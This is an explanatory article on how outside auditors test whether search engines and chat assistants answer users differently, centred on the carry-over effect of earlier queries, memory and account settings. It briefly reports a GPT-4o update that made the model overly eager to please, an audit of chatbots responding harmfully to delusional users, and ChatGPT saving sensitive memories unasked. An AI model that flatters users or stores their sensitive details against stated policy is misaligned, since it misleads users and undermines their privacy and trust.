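# The carry-over effect in audits of whether AI systems answer users differently

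## How outsiders test whether a system treats users differently

An algorithm audit is a test of a computer system by people who cannot see inside it. The auditor sends the system queries, records the answers and infers how the system behaves. Researchers have audited search engines, social media feeds and online shops, and now audit chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Many of these audits test whether a system treats different users differently. They share a difficulty called the carry-over effect, in which an earlier query from a user or account can change the system's answer to a later one. The auditor's own queries may therefore produce the differences the auditor is looking for.

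### Personalisation

Personalisation means that the operator of a service changes an answer according to who asks. People who search for "pizza" in New York and in Boston may get different restaurants, which helps both. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and also describes a less welcome case, demonstrated by the writer Eli Pariser. During the Egyptian revolution, a search for "Tahrir Square" gave some users news of the protests and others links to travel agencies. The second group could hardly know what they had missed, since search engines do not usually label personalised results.

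Only the operators know exactly how their systems treat different users, and they guard the details as trade secrets. Even publishing the code might not reveal discrimination. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) argue in *Auditing Algorithms* that nobody will find a line of code that orders illegal discrimination, because the harm may arise only when the algorithm runs on a particular set of data. They proposed borrowing the audit study from social science instead. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed this method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, some under the name Emily and some under the name Lakisha, and count the replies. Because the qualifications match, a difference in replies suggests that employers responded to the name.

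An auditor applies the same logic to a search engine or chat assistant by asking it the same test question from several accounts, then recording and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, personalisation is one possible explanation.

### Created accounts and recruited users

Auditors get their accounts in two main ways. They can create them, or they can recruit people who already have them.

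A sock puppet account is one that researchers create and operate to stand in for a user. Hannák and colleagues used such accounts to test Google and Bing, varying one trait at a time. To test gender, they created four accounts: one male, one female, one "other", and a second female account as a control. Each account ran the same 120 searches every day for 30 days. The two female accounts were identical, so the researchers used the differences between their results as a baseline for judging the other differences. They tested age, browser, location and several kinds of search and browsing history in the same way. In these tests, run in 2012 and 2013, only whether the user had logged in and where the user's internet address appeared to be measurably changed the results.

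Researchers who use sock puppets, or artificial accounts, know everything each account has done, but no real person has an account like that. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of YouTube, gives the example of a sock puppet whose whole history consists of misinformation videos. Real viewers have more complicated histories, and a recommendation system may respond to them differently. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) concludes that without a comparison against real users, nobody can tell whether an effect found with artificial profiles exists outside them.

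Outsiders can test a system by recruiting real users. Hannák and colleagues paid 300 people, 200 using Google and 100 using Bing, two dollars each to let a web page run 80 searches from their browsers. Each time a participant's query reached the researchers' server, they ran the same query in parallel from two nearly empty accounts. The participants' results differed from those accounts' results more often than the two accounts' results differed from each other. The researchers attributed the excess, which averaged 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing, to personalisation.

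That is a good measure of how much personalisation people receive but a poor guide to its cause, because the researchers did not know what the participants had searched for over the years or what Google had stored about them. When they checked the most personalised results by hand, most of the differences concerned location, often different branches of the same shop, even though every request had reached Google from the researchers' own IP address.

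Researchers have since applied the design to chat. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Google's Gemini, who pasted identical prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers back into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts directly to the underlying models, with no user attached. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a user and 35% of the time in the participants' accounts. The survey had only 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer ones in pilot tests, whereas researchers can run thousands of queries through a sock puppet account.

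### Why identical queries get different answers

Two accounts can receive different answers to the same question even when the system does not distinguish between their owners. Auditors call these differences noise, and they have several ordinary causes.

The system may have changed between one query and the next. Search engines constantly update their index, the stored catalogue of web pages they draw results from. A chat assistant's model can also change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 that made it noticeably more eager to please, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. An auditor who questioned the women's accounts on the 24th and the men's on the 26th could have mistaken the effect of the update for a striking bias. Willison (2025)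 noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates by then.

The answer can also depend on which machine handles the request. Hannák and colleagues found that Google's data centres sometimes returned different results for the same query, probably because their copies of the index differed slightly. Results can also vary by location, which Google sometimes gets wrong. Nine of the team's rented cloud machines began to receive British links because Google had wrongly placed their block of internet addresses in the United Kingdom, according to the team's project page, Northeastern University's *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. The team stopped using those machines.

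Server faults can also make a chat system answer users differently. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault from August 2025 that sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of the requests to one model. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again with the next message. An auditor could mistake this for personalisation, because the fault persists for the same user and asking the question again a minute later will not expose it.

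Providers also run A/B tests, in which they give two groups of users different versions of a product and compare their reactions. OpenAI did this before the April update, and according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the affair, the favourable ratings helped persuade the company to launch it. During such a test, two otherwise identical accounts can get different answers because they are in different groups.

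The last source is specific to systems that write text. A language model, the program behind a chat assistant, writes its answer one word at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. So if someone asks the same question twice, the wording of the answers will usually differ, and sometimes the substance will too.

Developers can turn off this random choice by setting a control called temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable word, but its answers can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers asked an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different texts, which were identical for the first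 102 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Then 992 of the 1,000 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

The cause was the way servers process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how many other requests arrive, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally probable, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. An outside auditor cannot make this change to a commercial assistant.

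A single difference between two accounts proves very little, because answers can vary even between identical accounts. The auditor has to know how much they vary and look for differences larger than that.

### Chat assistants, apps and the API

A search engine returns links to existing pages, so an auditor can easily compare two lists of results by counting the links they share and checking whether the order is the same. A chat assistant writes new text, which is harder to compare. Two answers can give the same advice in almost entirely different sentences, or match almost word for word but differ in an important figure. The auditor therefore has to decide what counts as a difference before measuring it.

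Along with the latest question, the model reads the conversation context, which is the earlier turns of the current conversation, including its own replies. This is why a user can write "make it shorter" and get a sensible result. Some assistants also have stored memory, which means they can use information from past conversations in new ones, so starting a new conversation does not necessarily give the auditor a fresh start.

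How much of this an auditor meets depends on the way in. Most people use the consumer app, on a phone or in a browser. Developers use the API, a programming interface through which their software sends requests straight to a model. Auditors like the API because it is fast and easy to automate, and because a request contains only what they put in it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, set out where the two routes diverge. The main points are these:

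| What can shape the answer | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions to the model | The provider adds hidden ones | The developer writes them, if there are any |
| Information about the user | Custom instructions, earlier turns, stored memory | Whatever the developer includes in the request |
| Settings for random sampling | The provider chooses them | The developer can adjust some of them |
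| Tools such as web search | May start automatically | Stay off unless the developer asks for them |
| Form of the answer | Formatted text with citations, possibly filtered | Raw text |

Between March and May 2026, the researchers measured the difference by putting the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat interface. They used new accounts, with memory switched off and a fresh chat for every question. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On one test of whether a model sides too readily with the user, the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 28 points. Adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions to the API requests hardly narrowed the accuracy gap, so the researchers could not say which layer was responsible. They also could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model.

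No fixed correction will turn an API result into an app result, because the gap changes direction between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the app, but with GPT-5 the app was somewhat worse. The gap can also widen over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, one version of Grok scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. Three months later, the API score was unchanged and the web score was close to zero.

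These results also make the Tesla figures harder to interpret. Wang, Ho and Koyejo compared real accounts in the app with API requests, so the gap they found combines the effect of users' histories with the effect of the app. An auditor who wants to know how an assistant treats its users has good reason to test the app, including the history it collects.

### One account, many questions

A researcher who mails out résumés contacts many employers, each only briefly, while a search engine auditor tests the same system repeatedly. Sandvig and colleagues point out that the early housing audits did not target a particular landlord, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets a particular platform and needs many tests to find anything. In Hannák and colleagues' gender experiment, each account made 3,600 searches in a month, so every search after the first came from an account with a history the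 auditors had created.

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor tests whether a search engine shows older and younger people different results for "mercury". The auditor uses one account for a fictional 25-year-old and another for a fictional 65-year-old, and shuffles the test questions separately for each. By chance, the older account searches for "is tuna safe to eat" just before "mercury", while the younger one searches for "planets visible tonight". The older account then gets pages about poisoning, and the younger one gets pages about the planet. The auditor wrongly concludes that the search engine steers older people towards health warnings because of their age, when the difference came from the previous searches.

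In chat the same mistake can be harder to spot. Suppose another auditor is checking whether an assistant gives men and women different career advice, and asks each account's test questions in one long conversation. On the account with a woman's name, the auditor happens to ask "What are the signs of burnout?" before "Should I ask for a raise?", and the assistant suggests waiting until she feels less exhausted. On the man's account, the question about the raise comes first, and the assistant writes a script for the negotiation. The woman never said she was exhausted. The advice came from the earlier question about burnout, but anyone comparing the two answers would suspect sexism. Repeating the whole conversation would average out some of the random variation in wording, but if the questions came in the same order each time, the burnout question would keep distorting the advice about the raise.

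Auditors sometimes want to study the effect of earlier messages. To find out whether an assistant treats pregnant users differently, an auditor might first fill an account with a month of questions about pregnancy. This is called a seeded history, which the auditor creates on purpose as the feature under test. The test questions that follow also become part of the account's history, so the system may draw on them as well as on the seeded messages.

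## The carry-over effect and how it was measured in web search

Hannák and colleagues named the carry-over effect in the first version of their Google study, which they presented at the WWW conference in 2013. They published an extended version in 2017, with results for Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine whose operator says it does not track users.

The 2013 definition covers any influence of one search on the results of a later one. In 2017 Hannák and colleagues tied the term to searches within one browsing session and to query refinement, a feature that combines consecutive queries to infer what the user wants. The broader 2013 definition is more practical for an auditor, who can observe that an earlier query changed the results but usually cannot tell which feature of the search engine caused the change.

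Search engines have good reason to combine queries, because people often search in steps. For example, someone who searches for "python" and then for "programming language" probably wants pages about Python (Hoang and colleagues, *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, 2015). According to Bruce Clay's *SMX West 2012* (2012), a marketing firm's notes on a session at an industry conference that year, Google's Jack Menzel compared the feature to working memory. He said that without it, searching would be like having to introduce yourself to someone every time you spoke to them.

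The same feature can produce odd results when two queries are unrelated. Hannák and colleagues searched for "hawaii" from an internet address in Boston, then immediately searched for "urban outfitters", a clothing retailer. Google listed the shop on Newbury Street in Boston, but also a Yahoo Answers page where someone had asked whether there was an Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. An auditor who saw only the second search might have concluded that Google was treating the user as a Hawaii resident.

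### The timing experiment

Hannák and colleagues then measured how close together two searches had to be for this to happen. In one browser, they searched for A, waited, and then searched for B, while in a second browser they searched only for B. They compared the two lists of results for B, repeated the procedure with different waits, and re-ran the experiment 50 times with different pairs of queries, such as "gay marriage" and "obama".

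They published the results for "test" followed by "touring". When the searches were less than ten minutes apart, the two browsers shared an average of seven of their ten results. The browser that had searched for "test" also received pages about the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine can think. Google had presumably combined the two queries and treated "touring" as a misspelling. After ten minutes the effect disappeared. The researchers report similar results for other pairs, and they waited 11 minutes between searches in the rest of the study.

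Their graph shows the overlap as a Jaccard index, which is the number of results that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct results across the two lists. The index ranges from 0, when the lists share no results, to 1, when they contain the same results. Two lists of ten that share seven results contain 13 distinct results, so their index is 7/13, or about 0.54. The index ignores order, so if an earlier search only moved a page from eighth place to first, the graph would not show it.

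The return to normal after ten minutes is evidence that the earlier search caused the differences, because differences between data centres or A/B test groups should not disappear when one browser waits longer before searching for B.

The effect appeared on Google whether or not the user had logged in, so an auditor could not avoid it by working without accounts. Hannák and colleagues ran the same experiments on Bing and DuckDuckGo and found no carry-over on either. They concluded that it was unique to Google, at least in the autumn of 2012.

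That conclusion is less secure for Bing than it looks. The journalist Danny Sullivan wrote in Search Engine Land's *Of "Magic Keywords" & Flavors Of Personalized Search At Google* that Bing also used people's previous queries, though he gave no example. Both accounts could be right if Bing combined queries only for certain pairs. Google told Sullivan that the newest form of its own feature affected about 0.3% of all searches. If Bing's version worked for one pair of queries in a hundred, a test of fifty randomly chosen pairs would miss it about 60% of the time.

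### A formula for carry-over

To write the measure down, let D stand for the difference between two answers. For search results, D could be 1 minus the Jaccard index, which makes it 0 when two lists contain the same pages. Then:

**Carry-over from A to B = D(B after A, B alone) − D(B alone, B alone again)**

The two-browser experiment measures D(B after A, B alone). To measure D(B alone, B alone again), the auditor needs a third browser that also searches only for B, at the same time as the other two.

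The subtraction is necessary because two runs of the same query can differ even with no earlier query. D is never negative, so these chance differences add to its average instead of cancelling out, however many runs the auditor includes. If A has no effect, the average of D(B after A, B alone) will equal the average of D(B alone, B alone again), and both will be above zero. Subtracting one average from the other then correctly gives zero.

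Hannák (2016), in *Personalization in Online Services*, uses the same reasoning to test whether a website treats Firefox and Safari users differently. Hannák notes that the method gives an overall rate but cannot show whether the browser or noise changed a particular result. Similarly, when a particular result changes after query A, the method cannot show whether the query or noise caused the change.

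Hannák and colleagues reported no such subtraction for the timing experiment. A pilot test elsewhere in the 2017 version gives a rough estimate of the noise. Two browsers with the same settings ran 120 searches a day for a week, and their results had an average Jaccard index of 0.998, so the noise in D was about 0.002. For "test" and "touring", D was about 0.46, so subtracting the noise would have changed it very little if "touring" was no noisier than the average query.

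The order of the results was much noisier. The researchers measured it with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of results in the same order on both lists, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Two lists in identical order score 1. The two matching browsers averaged 0.88, so about 6% of pairs had swapped places, or nearly three of the 45 pairs in a list of ten. An auditor who measured carry-over by order without subtracting this noise would find apparent carry-over between almost any two queries, including unrelated ones.

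The formula can also underestimate the effect when noise is high. Imagine that an earlier query changes 40% of the results and that noise, independently, changes 50%. Some results are affected by both but counted only once, so the total is 70%, not 90%. Subtracting the noise leaves 20%, half the real effect. With noise at 2%, the same calculation gives 39%. An auditor of a noisy system therefore has to reduce the noise as well as subtract it.

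### Profiles, drift and other accounts

An account's results can change over time because of a previous search, among other things, and search engines may also build up a long-term profile. In 2012, according to Search Engine Land, Google could use years of search history from signed-in users who had enabled the feature, and it kept a 180-day record for signed-out browsers. Sullivan saw the effect of profiling when he searched for "Windows 8". Microsoft's main Windows site came third, with a note that he had visited it five times, but it was not in the top ten in a fresh session. By contrast, when he searched for "flag" and then for "california", the search a moment earlier was enough to make Google add Wikipedia's page on the Californian flag.

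Search engineers treat a user's short-term and long-term behaviour as separate signals. *Modeling the Impact of Short- and Long-Term Behavior on Search Personalization* (Bennett, Chu and colleagues, 2012) examines how behaviour within a session interacts with a person's longer history. According to Bruce Clay's notes from a 2012 conference, Bing's Rangan Majumder described the long-term signal as who the user is and the short-term signal as what the user is trying to do now.

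An auditor can partly separate them by waiting. If an effect ends after ten minutes, a 180-day record is unlikely to be the cause. But the timing experiment used a single earlier query, so it did not measure the lasting effect of a long series of queries. One search for "test" may add almost nothing to a profile, while 120 test questions a day for a month could add a lot.

Carry-over may also persist after an auditor turns off personalisation. Google's current help page lists recent searches as part of the "context" of a query, separately from personalisation, and another page says Google still uses current searches after a user turns off personalised recommendations. Google made a similar distinction when it told the broadcaster CNBC that it did very little personalisation, and that what remained depended on location or "immediate context from a prior search", according to Search Engine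 Land's *Google admits it's using very limited personalization in search results*.

Drift, meaning change in the search engine itself, can distort a measurement of carry-over made with one browser. If an auditor searches for B, then A, then B again, the index may have changed between the two searches for B. The auditor can avoid this by searching for B at the same moment in two browsers, only one of which has just searched for A.

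Auditors can also check for drift with a single computer. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, searched for "best pizza places" before and after a search for train tickets to Manchester. After the train search, a Manchester result appeared among the pizza places, in both normal and incognito browsing, and it was gone ten minutes later. Drift could explain this only if the index had changed and then changed back at the right times. Auditors still guard against the carry-over effect. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), for instance, started each audit in fresh browsers.

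Accounts may also influence one another, even when they share no history. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) describes a test of this with Google's ads. A browser visited websites about cars, then loaded the home page of the *Times of India* up to ten times and recorded the text ads. In a randomly chosen half of the rounds, it ran alone. In the others, seven more browsers collected ads from the same page at the same time. The researchers repeated this procedure in four experiments. The browsers running alone received 37, 46, 58 and 57 different ads, and those running alongside others received 25, 33, 47 and 52.

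The browsers shared no cookies or stored files, and each round used a new main browser, so an earlier query from the same user cannot account for the gap. The researchers did not test whether the gap was statistically significant. They argued that anyone who assumes browsers do not affect one another should have to justify that assumption. The experiment concerned ads, which may behave differently from search results, but the same problem could affect the carry-over formula. In the formula, "B alone" means only that the browser itself has not searched for A. If a search for A in one browser affected the other, both would show its influence, and the measured carry-over would be too small.

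### The "Obama" and "Romney" searches

During the 2012 US presidential campaign, the *Wall Street Journal* found that Google often customised results for people who had recently searched for "Obama", but not for people who had recently searched for "Romney". Anyone who searched for "obama" and then for "iran", "medicare" or "gay marriage" was likely to see an extra news link with the note "You recently searched for obama". In terms of the formula, there was carry-over from "obama" to "iran" but none from "romney" to "iran".

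The *Journal* wrote that it had no indication of intentional bias, but other outlets were less careful. In Search Engine Land's *Why Google "Personalizes" Results Based On Obama Searches But Not Romney*, Sullivan quotes The Verge as reporting that the results "prioritize" Obama, and CNET as reporting a charge that Google was treating searches about the candidates unfairly.

The story had begun with a tip from DuckDuckGo, a competitor of Google. Its founder, Gabe Weinberg, has also given grants to help reporters hire programmers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018). DuckDuckGo had an obvious interest in such a finding, but others could check it. Sullivan got the same results signed in, signed out and in an incognito window.

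Google said that more people had searched for "Obama" followed by "Iran" than for "Romney" followed by "Iran". Its software used these common sequences to decide when one person's earlier query should affect the next. DuckDuckGo called the queries that triggered this "magic keywords". Google compared the feature to spelling correction and did not regard it as personalisation, because its effect on one person depended on what many others had searched for. The label makes little difference to an auditor, because the earlier query changes the answer either way.

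Outsiders could not check Google's explanation against its search records, but it fits what Sullivan found when he tried other subjects. A search for "hunger games" added a Hunger Games link to a later search for "amazon", but a search for "redshirts", a less popular novel, had no such effect. Political favouritism would not explain that difference. The links added after searches for Obama were also not always flattering to him. One that appeared for "medicare" was an article suggesting that both candidates were wrong about the programme, and only people who had searched for Obama saw it. That is a single example, and many such articles would have to be collected and rated to learn whether they helped Obama on average. The formula would not show this, because it measures how much the results changed and not whom the change favoured.

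The *Journal*'s tests also make individual profiling an unlikely explanation. About 80% of the people who searched for "obama" and then for the other terms saw at least some of the added links. Julia Angwin, who wrote the story, suggested calling this "mass customization". Sullivan did not know whether everyone had seen the same articles, but the label appeared even for a browser with no earlier history.

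The difference between the two candidates' names depended on the user's last query, not on the user's politics. A Romney supporter who searched for Obama could also get the added links. Suppose an auditor had created one account for a Democrat and one for a Republican, and had each account search for its party's candidate shortly before searching for "medicare". The results would have differed day after day, and the auditor could easily have reported that Google was showing Democrats and Republicans different news about Medicare because of their politics.

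## What a chat system keeps from earlier messages

On Google in 2012, one search could affect the next for about ten minutes. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry information over in more ways, several of which work between conversations held months apart.

Before each answer, a chat app's software puts together a text for the language model to read. The text contains the provider's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the software has selected from its records about the user. Chatting does not change the model itself, but an earlier message can affect a later answer if the message, or something derived from it, is in that text.

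Earlier messages can also affect later answers through training, but more slowly. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches this off, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in October 2026. But a newly trained model answers everyone, so an auditor would see its effect as a change in the system over time rather than a difference between accounts.

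The table lists the other routes. The ChatGPT entries are based on OpenAI's October page. The Claude entries are based on Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as it stood in late August 2026. The Gemini entries are based on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* from October 2026 and a Google help page on connected apps from early 2026.

| Route | What writes to it | What reads it | Does it fade? | What the user can see or delete |
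|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation context | Every message and answer in the conversation | Every later answer in the same conversation | Not with time, though a very long conversation can outgrow what the model can read | The whole conversation; opening a new one leaves it behind |
| Saved memories | The assistant, unprompted or at the user's request | New conversations | No set expiry | A list of entries to edit or delete |
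| Past chats | Every ordinary chat that stays in the history | ChatGPT and Gemini, when relevant; Claude, by searching, on paid plans | Gemini deletes chats after 18 months by default; OpenAI gives no time limit | The chats themselves, but only a partial summary of what ChatGPT has drawn from them |
| Custom instructions | The user | New conversations | No | The full text |
| Project memory | Conversations inside a project | Other conversations in the same project | No set expiry | The project's chats; resetting Claude's memory also deletes its project memories |
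| Connected accounts | Emails, files, searches and other activity outside the chat | Answers for which the software finds them relevant | Not while the app stays connected | The user can disconnect the app, but past chats may still contain the information |
| Account-level signals | The provider, the subscription, the user's location | The choice of model and features, and sometimes the answer | They change with the plan, the place or the provider's rollout | The plan, but usually not an experiment group |

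### The current conversation

Conversation context is the most reliable of these routes, because the model reads it before every answer. Personalisation settings do not remove it. According to Google, Gemini can still use the earlier part of a chat after the user switches off personalisation partway through.

Temporary chats stay out of the user's history, but earlier messages in the same chat remain in context. In Gemini, this context covers the last 24 hours of the chat. If an auditor asks ten test questions in one temporary chat, the earlier questions can affect the answers to later ones, even though they do not affect other conversations.

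Waiting does not remove the carry-over effect either. If someone reopens an ordinary chat after a month, the model reads the same turns as before. It may lose the earliest ones if the conversation grows too long, since every model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

### Saved memories and past chats

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes called saved memories. ChatGPT wrote them only during a chat, usually after a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI later acknowledged that the notes tended to go out of date.

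On 10 April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. A thread on the company's forum, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), explains that this includes information ChatGPT never saved as a memory. Before the change, a test question from a finished chat could carry over into a new one through memory only if ChatGPT had saved a note about it, and an auditor could check the list of saved memories. Now an old test question can affect the answer even when that list is empty.

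In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Dreaming* a more capable version of the background process that turns past chats into memories. The new version went first to paying users in the United States. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the older list of notes, so two accounts in the same audit may have different memory systems. On OpenAI's internal tests, recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. A 2025 measurement of carry-over between chats may therefore be too low for today's ChatGPT.

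OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for relevant context in a user's history when this is likely to improve the response, so it does not search the history before every answer. Carry-over may therefore appear in one answer and not the next, and an auditor cannot rule it out by checking a single question.

ChatGPT may also use stored memories when it writes a web search query, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. Suppose an auditor uses one account to ask for vegan recipes, then uses every account to ask for a good place to eat in Leeds. The first account may get different restaurants because ChatGPT used a different search query, even if the answer never mentions veganism.

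The current version of Claude's memory saves notes by topic during the chat, and the next conversation can use them straight away. The older version, which was still available on Enterprise plans in August 2026, summarised conversations once every 24 hours, so an auditor could sometimes finish a batch of separate conversations before any of them reached the summary.

By default, Claude does not save notes on sensitive subjects such as health, religion, politics or gender identity, which auditors often want to test. Users can turn on saving for these subjects, but Claude then saves only what comes up afterwards. The restriction applies only to saved notes, so a message about the user's religion still affects the rest of that chat.

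Claude can also search past chats on paid plans, so a free account and a paid account can retrieve different information even if their owners have typed the same messages. Claude displays each search in the conversation, which makes this kind of carry-over unusually easy to spot. What appears to be a later version of Anthropic's help page describes a switch that turns memory off for a single chat. Claude doesn't read or write notes in such a chat, but can still find it later when searching from another conversation.

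Gemini stores adult users' chats by default, under a setting called Keep Activity. In the UK, personalisation based on past chats was also on by default when it launched, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Gemini now has a page where users can read and correct what it has stored about them. According to Google's help page, only paying adults in the United States can use it, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account outside the United States, in a browser but not in the mobile app. Auditors therefore need to check each account's settings to know which features it has, because the help pages are not a reliable guide.

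The assistants sometimes show which stored information they used. ChatGPT may list sources under an answer, though OpenAI warns the list may omit some factors that shaped the answer. An older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, warns that Gemini's label for saved information can appear by mistake. These labels can help an auditor find carry-over, but a missing label does not rule it out.

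### Instructions, projects and connected accounts

Custom instructions are standing requests that the user writes in the settings, such as "always give me vegetarian recipes". A test question does not normally change them. Gemini is a partial exception, because a user can ask it during a chat to remember something, and it stores that request alongside those in the settings.

Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, which is a group of related conversations. ChatGPT has offered a similar option, project-only memory, since August 2025 (Willison, 2025, *ChatGPT release notes*). With this option, conversations inside a project can draw on one another, but not on conversations outside it, and outside conversations cannot draw on them. If an auditor puts all the test questions for one account into a single project, the account's older history outside the project is kept out, but earlier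 test questions can still affect the answers to later ones.

Connected accounts bring in material from outside the chat. ChatGPT can read Gmail if the user allows it, and in October 2026 OpenAI added Apple's mail and calendar, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Gemini can use a person's Google searches and YouTube history, so an old web search can affect a new chat answer. An auditor who reuses Google accounts from a search audit to test Gemini could bring the first audit's queries into the second.

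To remove such information, the user has to disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains it. Otherwise, Gemini could still find it in the app or a remaining chat. If the user deletes an email or photo in the connected app, Gemini's answers may take days to reflect the change.

Users can even move information between companies' assistants. Google's *Make the switch* describes how to ask another assistant for a summary of the information it has about the user and paste it into Gemini, which saves it. Claude has a similar experimental feature. A recruited user's Gemini account may therefore contain information from a year of conversations with ChatGPT, while a sock puppet account has no imported information unless the auditor adds it.

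### Account-level signals

Some differences between accounts have little to do with what users have typed. In October 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users the model GPT-6 Sol, but gave users on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan GPT-6 Luna. An auditor who compared a free account with a paid one would have been comparing two models. OpenAI also releases many features gradually, so accounts on the same plan may receive them on different days. Google collects the user's general location from the device, the IP address, or the home and work addresses in the Google account.

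Most of these signals are confounders, meaning other differences between accounts that an auditor could mistake for the effect under test. They would also cause carry-over if earlier messages changed them. For example, if a service moved accounts to a smaller model after they used up an allowance, an account that had been used to ask more test questions would get worse answers, whatever the questions were about.

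When the setting for referring to past chats is on, ChatGPT may use the account name if it is relevant, even if the user has never typed it in a chat. This matters if an auditor tests for gender bias by registering one account as Emily and another as Greg. Switching the setting off would reduce carry-over between the test questions, but it could also keep the names that the test depends on from reaching ChatGPT.

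OpenAI says that even when memory is off, it makes limited use of context from earlier messages for safety in rare, high-risk situations. This should not matter for most topics, but it could affect an audit that asks about suicide or violence.

### What ChatGPT had stored about real users

Two studies have examined the notes, called saved memories, that ChatGPT kept about real people. They do not show what ChatGPT can draw from past chats without saving a note.

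*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 80 regular users, each with at least 100 conversations. The users had requested their records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the researchers. Sixty-five of the users had at least one saved memory, and together they had 2,050 memories.

The researchers searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%, and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% on its own. The 96% may be slightly high, because the phrases listed in the paper are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But Garimella got a similar result in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, which used a larger and more international collection. Only 0.6% of its 12,112 memories, from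 766 users, showed any sign of an explicit request.

An auditor should therefore expect ChatGPT to save memories without being asked. How often it does so is harder to estimate. The 2,050 memories that Dash and colleagues studied came from conversations containing 22,971 user messages, or about one memory for every 11 messages. At that rate, 120 test questions would leave about 11 memories. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers counted only conversations that had produced at least one memory.

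The system can also infer something about the user from a question and save it as a note. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." That may well have been true, but an auditor asks questions to test the system, so they don't reflect the auditor's own tastes or troubles. If an auditor asked "What are the signs of burnout?" and the system noted that the user was worried about burnout, the note could affect career advice in a new conversation weeks later.

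Dash and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, compare each note with the user's history to see how closely it followed what the user had written. GPT-4o rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. They found that some of the low ratings were unfair, because ChatGPT had taken the information from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

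They also suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. On average, 47% of the words in a note also appeared in the message that triggered it. The figure rose to 84% when the comparison included the rest of the conversation and the user's older memories. This is weak evidence, because a longer text will contain more of the same words by chance. But if earlier memories do influence later ones, one test question could affect which notes ChatGPT writes after the next.

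Both studies found sensitive information in the memories. Dash and colleagues classed 28% of memories as personal data under the GDPR, such as names, and 7% as belonging to the law's special categories, which include religion, sexual orientation and health. Health was by far the most common of these. More than half of the users with memories had at least one in a special category, although according to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive details unless asked. Garimella classed only 0.7% of memories as highly sensitive and found that about 65% revealed no more than a preference, a project or a working style.

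The gap between 7% and 0.7% is at least partly due to different definitions. Garimella's category was much narrower. Its examples included an active mental-health crisis, domestic violence and immigration status, while any mention of a health condition could count towards the 7%. Both studies also used a language model to label the memories. Dash and colleagues checked the labels on 100 memories by hand and agreed with the model 74% of the time on average, and Garimella describes the larger analysis as a first pass. The percentages are rough, but they make it plausible that a test question about a medical symptom could lead the system to save a note about the user's health.

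Garimella found that 5.8% of memories contained identifying information about someone other than the user, including children's names and spouses' employers. An auditor who asks for advice on behalf of an invented friend may therefore leave details about that friend in the account's memory.

### The assistant's answers become part of the history

A search engine may record which results a user clicks on, but the next search does not normally depend on results the user ignored. A chat model takes its own earlier answers as input, along with the user's questions. The provider can also keep those answers after the conversation ends. Google's list of the data it collects from Gemini includes the text Gemini generates, summaries of chats and "personalised insights".

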